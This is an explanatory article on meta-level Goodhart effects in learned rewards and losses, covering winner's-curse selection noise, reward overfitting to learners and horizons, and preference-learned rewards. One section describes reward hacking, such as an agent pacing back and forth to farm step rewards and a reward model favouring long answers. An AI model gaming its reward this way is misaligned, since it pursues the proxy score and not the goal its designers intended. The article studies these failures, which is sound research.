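# Meta-level Goodhart effects in learned reward and loss functions

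## How rewards and losses are learned, and how their scores can mislead

A reward function or loss function is a formula that turns a machine-learning model's behaviour into a number. Training pushes the number up if it is a reward and down if it is a loss, so the formula largely determines what the model learns to do. People usually write these formulas by hand, but researchers have also built programs that search for them. Such a program proposes a formula, trains a model with it, measures how well the trained model does its job, then changes the formula and tries again. A reward or loss found this way is called a learned objective. The term also covers learned update rules, which directly compute the change to a model's parameters.

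A search of this kind favours whatever worked with the tasks, simulator, learning algorithm and training length it used. If one of these changes, the winning formula may do no better than the hand-written one it beat. A meta-level Goodhart effect occurs when the score that guided the search stops indicating how useful the objective is more widely, because the search selected the objective for that score. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control.

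### Two nested loops

In a simple example, an agent on a grid of squares has to reach a goal square. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what it observes to an action. After each move, the reward function produces a number. The return is the sum of these numbers over an episode, often with later ones counting for less. The simplest reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. An untrained agent moving at random seldom reaches the goal, so this reward gives it little to learn from. A designer might therefore add a bonus for visiting new squares or for moving in some direction. The symbol φ (phi) stands for the sizes of those bonuses or, more generally, for whatever numbers or code specify the objective.

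The inner loop trains a new, random policy on one grid while φ stays fixed. The algorithm, the network and their settings make up the inner learner. Training stops after a set number of updates or moves, called the training horizon. The outer loop then measures the outer score, which is how often the trained agent reaches the goal, ignoring the bonuses. It uses this score to adjust φ, for example by following a gradient, making random mutations or having a language model rewrite the reward code, and then starts new inner loops.

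Scoring the agent by something other than φ matters because, if φ were also the score, the easiest solution for the search would be a reward that is at its maximum whatever the agent does. *Subjective functions* (2025) gives this as the reason such systems tie the outer loop to an objective measure of task performance.

*Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (Jackson, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system much like the grid example. Its grids vary in size, walls, starting position and the objects that carry reward. The learned objective is an update rule, which the outer loop changes to raise the return of the agents trained with it. The same structure works without any agent. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that develops a loss function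 for image classifiers using feedback from two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The final score comes from a classifier trained with that loss on a third collection, CIFAR-100. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are then the meta-training tasks, and CIFAR-100 is a meta-test task, which the outer loop never uses.

### The outer score and its gap

The quantity that the outer loop would like to maximise is

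J(φ; D, A, T, S) = the expected result of the agent that learner A produces after T steps of training on φ,

where the tasks come from a distribution D and run in simulator S, and the expectation averages over tasks, random initial networks and all other chance events. Jackson and colleagues use nearly this formula, with the length of an agent's training included among the properties of the task. *MLREF* (2026) sets out a "reward design problem" with the same ingredients: an environment, a set of candidate rewards, a training algorithm and a fitness function that rates the trained policy. The best reward, on this definition, is best for that environment and that algorithm. Nothing in it asks for more, and sometimes nothing should, since an agent that can plan only a few moves ahead may do better with a reward fitted to its limits.

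No search can compute J exactly. It trains agents on a finite number of tasks with a finite number of random seeds (a seed fixes the sequence of random numbers in a run), averages their results, and gets an estimate Ĵ(φ). It then returns the candidate with the highest estimate, φ*. The gap between that score and the score under new conditions, marked with primes, is

Ĵ(φ*) − J(φ*; D′, A′, T′, S′).

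Changing one thing at a time splits the gap into parts that add up to the whole. Moving from Ĵ to J under the original conditions gives the part due to the finite sample of tasks and seeds. Replacing D with D′ then gives the part due to tasks, replacing A with A′ gives the part due to the learner, and so on for the horizon and simulator. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the corresponding distinction for tasks, between error on new tasks from the training distribution and error on tasks from a different one. Broadly, meta-overfitting is a gain in outer score that does not carry over to other conditions, but *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term only when the gain does not carry over to other tasks from the same distribution.

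The size of each part depends on the order of the changes, because the conditions interact. Suppose a learned reward has these scores:

| | Short training | Long training |
|---|---|---|
| Original learner | 80 | 75 |
| New learner | 70 | 40 |

Switching the learner first loses 10 points, and then training longer loses another 30. Training longer first loses 5 points, and then switching the learner loses another 35. The total is 40 either way. A standard way to get a single split is the Shapley value, which averages a factor's contribution over all possible orders. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses it to divide a model's change in performance among several shifts in its data. Here it would assign 22.5 points to the learner and 17.5 to the longer training. This split is fair, but it hides the most useful fact in the table, that neither change does much harm alone.

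J may also fall only because the new tasks are harder. If a learned reward drops from 80 to 60 in a new simulator while a hand-written one drops from 70 to 50, the learned reward keeps its 10-point advantage. The relevant comparison is therefore between the learned objective and a baseline, with both trained under the same new conditions.

### Winners by luck

Part of the gap can appear before any condition changes. Suppose a search tries 100 reward functions that all have a true score of 50. Each evaluation trains one agent from scratch and scores it, and the results have a standard deviation of 10 because the starting networks and exploration are random. The search averages four evaluations per candidate, so the standard error is 10/√4 = 5. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winning reward function's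 measured score will therefore average about 50 + 2.5 × 5 = 62.5.

A retraining test freezes that reward and trains new, randomly initialised agents on it. These agents average 50. With 16 evaluations per candidate, the standard error is 2.5 and the winner scores about 56.3. This halves the false gain but takes 1,600 training runs instead of 400. The false gain grows more slowly than the number of candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the expected maximum as 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. With a standard error of 5, the winners would score about 55 and 59.

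In a real search, some candidates are better than others. Hu and Tang's model assumes normally distributed true differences with variance s² and independent errors with variance e². The real share of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is then s²/(s² + e²). If the 100 rewards had true scores with a standard deviation of 5 around 50, and the standard error were also 5, that share would be one half. The winner would score about 67.7 in the search and about 58.9 on a retest, which is still better than average but by half as much as first measured.

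Reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards, is noisy enough to make this a practical problem. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) used automatic tuners to choose the settings of a standard learning algorithm on Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that must swing itself upwards. One tuner, working with a single seed, found settings that scored 70.6 on that seed (lower is better) but averaged 341.3 on ten fresh seeds. Using more tuning seeds did not reliably help. With five, the same tuner's test score worsened to 465.1, while plain random search improved from 136.8 with one seed to 100.1 with ten. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over more seeds can make the search harder. The 100-reward example leaves this out because its list of candidates is fixed, whereas a real search generates new candidates based on earlier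 scores.

In 2026, Hu and Tang found the same inflation in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better. When the loop used 16 test items to choose among rewrites, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These loops select instructions rather than rewards, but they use the same keep-if-better step. A more accurate score did not always come with a better final choice. True gains grew with the number of test items on a question-classification task, but not on a set of school mathematics problems.

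### Real gains that stay where the search found them

A learned reward can show the same gain in every retest on the environments used in the search and still be useless in others. In the grid example, suppose the goal lies towards the upper right in every grid used for the search. A reward with a bonus for moving up and right teaches agents quickly. It scores 70 where the plain reward scores 50, and it scores 70 again with new agents and new seeds, because the bonus does help on these grids. If the goal is in the lower left, the bonus leads agents away from it, and the score falls to, say, 20, while the plain reward still scores 50. Detecting this problem would have taken a few grids with the goal somewhere else, not more seeds.

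Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, documented such a case in a neighbouring field, the automatic tuning of solvers for logical satisfiability problems. Tuning made one solver, Lingeling, faster on a mixed set of industrial training problems but not on the test problems, and the tuned versions' training and test scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15. The benchmark's makers had moved the hardest problems out of the training set and used them as the test set. On another benchmark, where the problems were all of one kind, the correlation was 0.99 and the speed-up carried over to the test problems. Whether a selected result holds up therefore depends largely on how closely the problems used in the search resemble the later ones.

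The machine used for tuning can also affect the results. Eggensperger and colleagues tuned three solvers on Amazon's cloud and on a university cluster, and the solver that came first on one system came second on the other. They warned that the exact figures might change in a rerun, because each was the best of 12 tuning runs. Their catalogue lists over-tuning to seeds, to problems and to machines separately, and the remedies differ. For example, adding seeds doesn't help if the search used the wrong problems.

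### Variants of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In a search for objectives, the proxy is an objective's estimated outer score and the goal is its usefulness beyond the search.

Their regressional variant has the form M = G + noise, where M is the proxy and G is the goal, so selecting for a high M also selects for high noise. The 100 equal rewards are the limiting case, in which G does not vary and selection acts only on noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it seemingly the easiest to beat, by Bayesian reasoning. Hu and Tang's formula for how much of a lead is real is one such correction.

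The extremal variant arises when selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. If a reward that a person would think of writing helps on the search grids, it probably tends to help on other grids too. A strong search goes beyond such rewards and finds ones tailored to the position of the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways for this to happen. In model insufficiency, the observations were too few or too narrow to reveal the true relationship, as when every grid has the goal in the same corner. In a change of regime, the relationship itself differs beyond some point. For example, a small directional bonus only speeds up exploration, but past a certain size it outweighs the reward for reaching the goal.

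This can happen without noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the true outcome rises with the size of a treatment up to t₀, between 0 and 1, then falls to zero at the maximum size, 1. A misspecified model recommends the maximum and overstates its outcome by (1 + t₀)/2 times the best attainable outcome. With t₀ = 0.8, the model predicts 90% of the best attainable outcome, while the true outcome is zero. Splitting the sample, the usual guard against overfitting, does not prevent the error.

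The examples match the variants less closely than they seem to. A score component specific to the search tasks will recur in every retest on those tasks, yet across candidates it can behave just like the noise term in M = G + noise. A change of simulator may hurt a hand-written reward as much as a learned one, in which case the cause is a shift in conditions, not a Goodhart effect. Only a comparison with objectives that the search did not select, or selected less strongly, can show how much selection contributed.

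Further selection can be merely wasted, or it can do damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the first case the weak form of the law and the second the strong form, and prove that the difference depends on the tails of the discrepancy between proxy and goal. Long tails, meaning a fair chance of very large discrepancies, favour the strong form. Manheim and Garrabrant's remaining variants are the causal, in which an intervention breaks a causal link, and the adversarial, which involves another agent with its own goals, but a search over formulas can go wrong without either.

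### Reward hacking and wrong goals

In ordinary reward hacking, the reward stays fixed and the policy exploits it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a setting in which an agent optimises a proxy reward that only approximates the designer's preferences over outcomes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example for language models. If long answers tend to be good for reasons other than their length, a reward model may still learn to favour length, and selecting answers by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

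If a reward on the grid gives one point for every step towards the goal and no penalty for steps away, an agent can collect points by moving back and forth without ever arriving. An outer loop that counts arrivals would give this reward a low score, but only if its own inner learner finds the exploit within the training horizon. A stronger learner, or the same one given more time, might find it after the search has ended. Ordinary reward hacking in the inner loop can therefore cause a gap between a reward's score during the search and its performance with a different learner or horizon.

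An outer score can also measure the wrong thing from the start. Suppose the designer wanted the agent to reach the goal without crossing the flower beds, but the outer loop counts only arrivals. The search may then return a reward that trains agents to cross the flower beds on every grid, with any learner, for any length of training. Its score holds up on fresh seeds and on meta-test tasks, and the gap is zero. More tasks and simulators would give the same result, so the designer has to change what the outer score counts.

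## Rewards chosen for agents with short planning or short lifetimes

A reward that suits only one kind of agent can be what its designer needs. Around 2010, researchers at the universities of Michigan and Massachusetts studied such rewards, searching for the one that would make a particular agent perform best given its weaknesses.

### The optimal reward problem

A reward function usually does two jobs. It measures how well the agent is doing, and it is the signal that the agent learns from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the two. They kept the designer's measure fixed, calling it fitness by analogy with evolution, and let a search choose the signal. The optimal reward is

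r* = the reward r in the search set that maximises E[F(h)],

where h is everything that happens to the agent over its life while it learns from r, and F(h), the fitness of that history, plays the part of the outer score. As with J, the average is over environments and chance, and the best reward can change with the learner or the length of its life. If the search set includes the designer's own reward, r* can't do worse than that reward for the agent in question.

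In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst. Every reward that beat the best one based on eating alone also penalised thirst, and a penalty of 0.04 worked best. Under some rewards the agent was thirsty far less often, but water became so attractive that the agent ate too little.

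### How the length of life changes the best reward

In a second task, the agent had to open boxes to find food. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) lists different best rewards for lives of 10,000 and 20,000 steps. In the shorter life, a hungry agent did best with a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half open. In the longer life, the best reward for that state was −0.01, compared with −0.05 for every other hungry state. However, length was not the only difference between the two lives, because the boxes held food throughout the shorter one but only in the second half of the longer one.

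Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), describes a cleaner test. An agent on a six-by-six grid can eat worms in one corner, or carry a worm past some barriers to another corner and exchange it for a fish. The designer's reward is 0.04 for a worm and 1 for a fish. Eating worms is easy to learn, since the agent only has to find them and stay there. Fishing takes about 12,000 steps to learn, partly because the agent has to carry the worm all the way without eating it.

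The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. Sorg searched over rewards for being full (having just eaten a fish), hungry (having just eaten a worm) or famished (having just eaten nothing). He repeated the search for lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps, in increments of 1,000.

| Length of life | Best reward for eating a worm | Best reward for eating a fish |
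|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 steps | Slightly positive | Zero |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 steps | Strongly positive | Strongly negative |
| 26,000 steps or more | Strongly negative | Strongly positive |

In the middle range, the agent has time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it, so the best reward punishes what the designer values most. A rough calculation shows why the switch comes so late. Over 26,000 steps, an agent that eats a worm every step collects 0.04 × 26,000 = 1,040. An agent that spends the first 12,000 steps learning to fish must average about 0.074 per step over the remaining 14,000 to catch up, which means eating a fish every 13 or 14 steps.

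The designer's reward did worse than the optimal reward at every lifetime length. To help it, Sorg added the same constant to all three values, which leaves the designer's preferences unchanged but affects how a new agent explores. Even with the best constant, agents did not switch to fishing until lives reached 40,000 steps. Beyond that point, the optimal reward's lead stayed at about 450.

The best rewards for lifetimes of 25,000 and 26,000 steps are close together in the search, but they train different behaviour. The first leads the agent to settle on eating worms, while an agent trained with the second falls behind as it learns to fish, then overtakes the worm-eater by step 26,000. Reusing the first reward for a longer lifetime would therefore produce an agent that never takes up fishing. The lifetime at which fishing becomes the better choice also depends on the learner. When Sorg made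 the agent act at random more often, it had more trouble carrying a worm without eating it, and eating worms remained the better choice up to longer lifetimes.

### Making up for shallow planning

A short life limits how much an agent can learn. An agent may also be limited in how far ahead it can plan, and Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested whether a different reward could compensate for that. Their agent learns a model of its environment, which gives the probability T̂(s′|s, a) of reaching situation s′ after taking action a in situation s. It then computes the value of each action d steps ahead:

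Q_d(s, a) = Σ T̂(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q_(d−1)(s′, a′)], with Q_0 = 0.

The sum runs over possible next situations s′, the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. The agent takes the action with the highest Q_d and breaks ties at random. With d = 0 all its actions are random, and with d = 1 it considers only the next reward.

The environment was a three-by-three grid of corridors with a worm at the end of one of them. Whenever the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The designer's reward was 1 per worm. From the worst starting point, an agent had to look eight steps ahead to find any reward, so a shallower planner often wandered at random. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions that the agent had not recently taken in its current position. The bonus was proportional to 1 − 1/c, where c is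 the number of steps since the agent last took that action there. They searched for the best mixture of bonus and worm reward at each planning depth from 0 to 9, then evaluated each best mixture in 200 new trials of 200,000 steps, so the gains are unlikely to come from picking mixtures that scored well by chance.

At planning depth 0, the reward made no difference because the agent did not use it. At depth 8 and above, the designer's own reward was already optimal. At depths in between, the new reward produced large gains, and at some of these depths it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

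The same bonus helped an agent with unlimited planning but poor sight, which could see the worm only when standing on it. With the designer's reward, this agent got stuck and ate almost nothing, while an agent acting at random ate about 6 worms per 1,000 steps. With the best mixture, it ate about 75. An agent that kept track of which corridors it had already checked ate about 115, so the bonus recovered much, but not all, of what the limited agent had lost.

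The improvement depends on changing the agent's behaviour permanently. Singh and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that potential-based shaping, a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged, can't do this. In planning agents, the more common remedy for short planning is to estimate the value of the positions where the search stops. Sorg found that changing the reward worked better than this for several types of planner, in tests that included the board game Othello.

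### A bonus that helps one planner and misleads another

A small maze shows what can happen when a different agent uses such a reward. The agent starts at a fork and can't turn back. One path runs east and reaches food on the third step. The other goes one step north, then ten steps east to a dead end. The designer's reward is 1 for reaching the food and 0 otherwise.

An agent that looks one step ahead sees no reward on either path, so it picks one at random and finds the food half the time. If every step east earns a bonus of 0.3, the first step on the food path is worth 0.3 and the first step north is worth 0, so this agent always reaches the food.

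An agent that looks eleven steps ahead can see the whole of both paths. Without the bonus, it always chooses the food. With the bonus, the food path is worth 3 × 0.3 + 1 = 1.9 and the dead end is worth 10 × 0.3 = 3, so it always goes to the dead end. If later rewards count in full, the results at each planning depth are:

| Steps of look-ahead | Finds food without bonus | Finds food with bonus of 0.3 |
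|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 to 7 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 or more | 100% | 0% |

A bonus of 0.1 would have been safe at every depth, because the food path would then be worth 1.3 and the dead end only 1. Any bonus below 1/7 is also safe at every depth. But if the outer loop scores bonuses by training the one-step agent, 0.1 and 0.3 both get a perfect score, so the score does not favor the safe one.

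Both bonuses help the agent used in the search because they supply what that agent can't see. A reward that ignored the agent's limits would not have produced this gain. The reward's dependence on the agent becomes a fault only when someone reuses the reward with an agent that has different limits.

If the agent stays the same, such a reward can carry over well to other environments. Sorg and colleagues tested this with an agent whose model could not represent parts of its environment. In the first environment, the agent could not tell apart the two squares of a dark room. In the second, a fan blew it away from the food. They searched for a reward in each environment, and both times they found one that heavily penalized situations the agent's model predicted badly and gave a small bonus for actions it had seldom tried. They then used each reward in the other environment.

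| Reward | Worms per 1,000 steps, dark room | Worms per 1,000 steps, fan |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's own | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Found in the dark room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Found with the fan | 89.6 | 80.6 |

The reward from the dark room achieved about 95% of the possible gain in the fan environment, and the reward from the fan environment achieved all of it in the dark room. Both rewards lead the agent to go around the places it misjudges, which helps wherever a detour exists. Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary illustration, and the two environments are closely related.

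Some changes to the learner also have little effect on which reward works best. Using Acrobot, a simulated arm, Sorg and colleagues varied how finely the agent divided up the arm's positions and speeds. The best reward they found was about the same each time, the height of the tip minus 0.1, though it brought no improvement at the coarsest setting.

### Rewards that survived a change of agent

Most of these experiments tested many candidate rewards, which is practical only when a reward has few adjustable numbers. Sorg's thesis also describes a method that adjusts the reward by following a gradient. Guo, Singh and colleagues adapted this method in *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2016) to learn a bonus for a planner that samples possible futures in Atari games. Planners of this type can do badly when they can't search deeply or sample many futures.

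Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, went further and made the reward a neural network. The network receives the agent's whole history, including its actions and the task's rewards, and produces the only reward the agent learns from. The outer loop calculates how a small change to the network would affect the agent's updates and, through them, the total task reward over a lifetime of many episodes. A lifetime can contain thousands of updates, so Zheng and colleagues carried this calculation through only a limited number of them and trained a second network to estimate the task reward over the rest of the lifetime.

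Zheng and colleagues tested transfer on a grid with three objects, A, B and C. At the start of each lifetime, the task draws a value for A between −1 and 1, for B between −0.5 and 0, and for C between 0 and 0.5. With the learned reward, a new agent avoids B, tries A and C once each, and then returns to whichever was better. This strategy performed nearly as well as the best one they could design by hand. Results were worse when they scored rewards by single episodes instead of whole lifetimes, because an episode spent discovering that A is bad then counts only against the reward.

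Zheng and colleagues then trained new agents on the frozen reward, with three separate changes:

- They reversed the agent's controls, so that left meant right and up meant down.
- They added four diagonal moves.
- They replaced the actor-critic algorithm used in the search, which adjusts a policy directly, with Q-learning.

The reward still helped the new agents in all three cases. Zheng and colleagues claim only that it remained useful, since they present the results as learning curves and don't give a percentage for how much performance was retained. They attribute its success with new controls to its responding to changes in the agent's situation rather than to the actions that caused them. The network received the actions as input, so it must have learned to give them little weight.

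They also compared the learned reward with two methods that transfer a trained policy instead. With the original controls, one of these, RL², outperformed the learned reward because its agents already knew how to move around the grid, while an agent trained on the reward had to learn this first. Both policy-transfer methods did badly when the controls were reversed.

These results are consistent with those of Sorg and colleagues. In the maze, the bonus makes up for a weakness that the far-sighted planner doesn't have. On the grid with three objects, both learning algorithms start without prior knowledge and benefit from being steered away from B and towards testing A and C, so the new agents shared the weakness that the reward was built to correct. The tests covered only this small task, and no test used the reward with an agent that could plan ahead.

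Other learned features of a reward may be more fragile. In a variant of the task, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, and the learned reward began discouraging the current best choice a few episodes before each swap. This made the agent less committed to that choice and quicker to adapt. If the swaps came every 400 episodes, the same reward would presumably push the agent away from a good choice much too early.

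## Rewards fitted to one learning algorithm or one agent

Sorg and his colleagues deliberately fitted rewards to particular agents. A designer can do the same by accident, by adjusting a reward until one agent learns well and then giving that reward to other agents as though it only described the task.

Many hand-written rewards come about like this, with a person as the outer loop. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners, and 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same for all eight driving papers whose authors described their process. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), people jokingly call the process "graduate student descent".

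### A task with four adjustable numbers

Booth and colleagues used a shorter version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water task, in which a thirsty agent cannot eat. Each episode lasts 200 steps on a 4×4 or 6×6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. On every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks.

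The true metric M is again the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The reward has four weights, one for each condition the agent can be in:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The reward [a, b, c, d] = [0, 0, 1, 1] is identical to the true metric. A designer who wants faster learning might raise b above a, so that the agent gains reward from drinking before it has found the food. Because none of the weights depends on the agent's position, the designer can do little to tailor the reward to a learner.

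Booth and colleagues call a combination of algorithm, settings and environment a learning context. A reward r₁ is overfit to a context D₁ if some other reward r₂ exists such that

E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁], but E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D],

where D is a wider range of contexts.

### The same rewards with different learners

For the first experiments, Booth and colleagues chose the weights from nine values between −1 and 1. They dropped combinations that plainly teach the agent to stay at the water and drink, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward for 2,000 episodes and summed M over all of training, so a reward scored well if it led agents to eat early and often.

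They then changed the learning rate, which controls how far each experience moves the agent's estimates, or the discount factor γ. A reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value with γ = 0.99, 11% with γ = 0.8, and 0.1% with γ = 0.5.

Some rewards worked with one discount factor and failed with another. In 1,000 further runs, agents trained on the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged a total of about 94,000 well-fed steps with γ = 0.8 (47 per episode) and about 13,000 with γ = 0.99 (6 per episode).

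The best reward changed too. With γ = 0.99 it was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which gives an episode a total of 0.55M − 10, the true metric M rescaled and shifted. Like the constant that Sorg added to his rewards, this change can only affect how the agent learns. With γ = 0.5 the best reward was [−1, −1, 0, 1], which also distinguishes between being fed while thirsty and while not thirsty. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the best reward for one context significantly outperformed one of the top three from another.

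Booth and colleagues tested only 107 rewards on neural-network learners, because each run took 3 to 11 minutes. All 107 were written by people in their later study. They compared Q-learning with DDQN, its neural-network version, and with PPO and A2C, which adjust a policy directly. The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the rewards' scores in each pair of contexts. It is 1 if both contexts put the rewards in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

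| Contexts compared | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

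Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.12 means that two contexts agree on which of two rewards is better 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. PPO and A2C agreed most, and the plain metric was the best reward for both. DDQN and Q-learning, though also related, did not agree at all.

Some of this disorder is noise. The most extreme case was the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], which averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C over ten runs. In 30 more runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference is real, but it shrank by nearly half, as one would expect after picking the most extreme case from a long list. Averages of ten runs are evidently noisy, and this noise pulls rank correlations towards zero even when the true orders agree. Comparing two batches of runs with identical settings would show how much noise alone lowers the correlation.

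A reward fitted to one learner can also distort research on learning algorithms. Suppose a team tunes a reward with its new algorithm, then removes one component of the algorithm to test whether it helps. Performance may drop only because the reward suited the complete algorithm. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining one fixed reward that states the problem and is used for scoring, and a second that is treated as a setting of the learner and can change with it.

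### Thirty people design a reward

Booth and colleagues tested whether people produce such rewards in practice by giving 30 participants an hour with the same task. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and 17 were doctoral students. Each participant chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward, trained at least three agents, and submitted one combination. The ten best submissions would earn a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants struggled with the six-by-six grid, so the other 18 used the smaller one.

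Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. All but one participant added incentives to the metric, although every available algorithm could learn from the metric alone.

Booth and colleagues tested for overfitting by training DDQN, PPO and A2C agents on every reward each participant had tried, using standard settings rather than the participant's own. They counted a participant as having overfitted if a discarded reward scored over 20,000 more than the submitted one with at least one of the three algorithms, which is four extra well-fed steps per episode over 5,000 episodes. The test covered the 22 participants who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was correct at least in the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One of them had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

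The 68% figure is rough. The test doesn't check that the submitted reward did better with the participant's own algorithm, as the formal definition requires, so it also counts people who simply chose a bad reward. A reward that was best on average over the three algorithms would still fail the test if it lost clearly on one. Ten-run averages can also be wrong by more than 20,000, as the rerun with DDQN showed. But the test compares a reward only with others by the same participant, so it would miss a participant whose rewards all suited the same learner.

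Booth and colleagues also computed the best policy for each submitted reward and found that 16 of the 30 encoded the wrong behaviour when food and water were in opposite corners. One was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. On the smaller grid, the food can be nine steps from the water, and the chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Standing at the water earns a safe 0.5 per step, so the best policy is to stay there. If the food is only three steps away, the chance is 73% and the trip is worth making. Changing the learner can't repair such a reward, though a learner too weak to find the best policy may hide the fault.

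Booth and colleagues trace this mainly to how people think about rewards. Most participants (83%) rated each condition by how good it was, and only 30% mentioned how those numbers add up over an episode. The experiments covered one small task, so they show that rewards can depend heavily on the learner, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

### Tuning a reward without training an agent

A designer can also adjust a reward without training anything between adjustments. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a vehicle must land between two flags. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips, an expert's choice from each pair, and the total reward their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's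 choices, calculated as a rank correlation like the one in the table above.

Muslimani and colleagues then trained new agents on the final rewards, using five seeds for each reward. The agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts with rewards from the six people who saw the score, and in 20% with rewards from the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. No agent was trained during the tuning, so the weights could not adapt to how one agent learned. The weights could still fit the 15 pairs too closely, and retraining with new seeds does not test whether the rewards work with a different algorithm.

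### Rewards learned from preferences

The expert's choices can replace hand-set weights entirely. In preference-based reward learning, a neural network assigns a reward to every step, and R₁ and R₂ are its totals for two clips. The usual model of how people choose between clips is

P(first clip preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)),

so a lead of 2 means an 88% chance of being chosen. Fitting the network means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely.

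The clips usually come from an agent that is training on the reward at the same time. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call this agent the sampler in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. The sampler acts, someone compares clips of its behaviour, the reward network trains on the comparisons, the sampler trains on the new reward, and the cycle repeats.

This procedure fits the reward to preferences and does not select it for the results of training with it, so a failure here is not strictly a meta-level Goodhart effect. The case belongs here because the retraining test, which gives the frozen reward to a new agent, exposes the same dependence on one agent. Researchers often judge such a reward by how well the sampler behaves, but the sampler and the reward developed together, and the retraining test separates them. Ibarz and colleagues ran such a test on Atari games in 2018,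 and McKinney and colleagues later devoted a whole paper to it.

### Better samplers, worse rewards

McKinney and colleagues ran the test in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. A program chose between clips using the true reward and the formula above. Each run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread over 50 rounds.

They varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons the same. The sampler trained for 20,000 steps per round at the smallest budget and 160,000 at the largest. For each budget, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward, or 50 retrainings in all. The new agents used the same algorithm and settings as the sampler.

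Samplers with larger budgets earned more true reward, but new agents trained on the resulting rewards earned less. Choosing rewards by the samplers' performance alone would therefore have selected the worst ones for retraining. Since the algorithm was the same, the difference must have come from the new agents' starting point and from their learning from a finished reward instead of one that changed as they improved.

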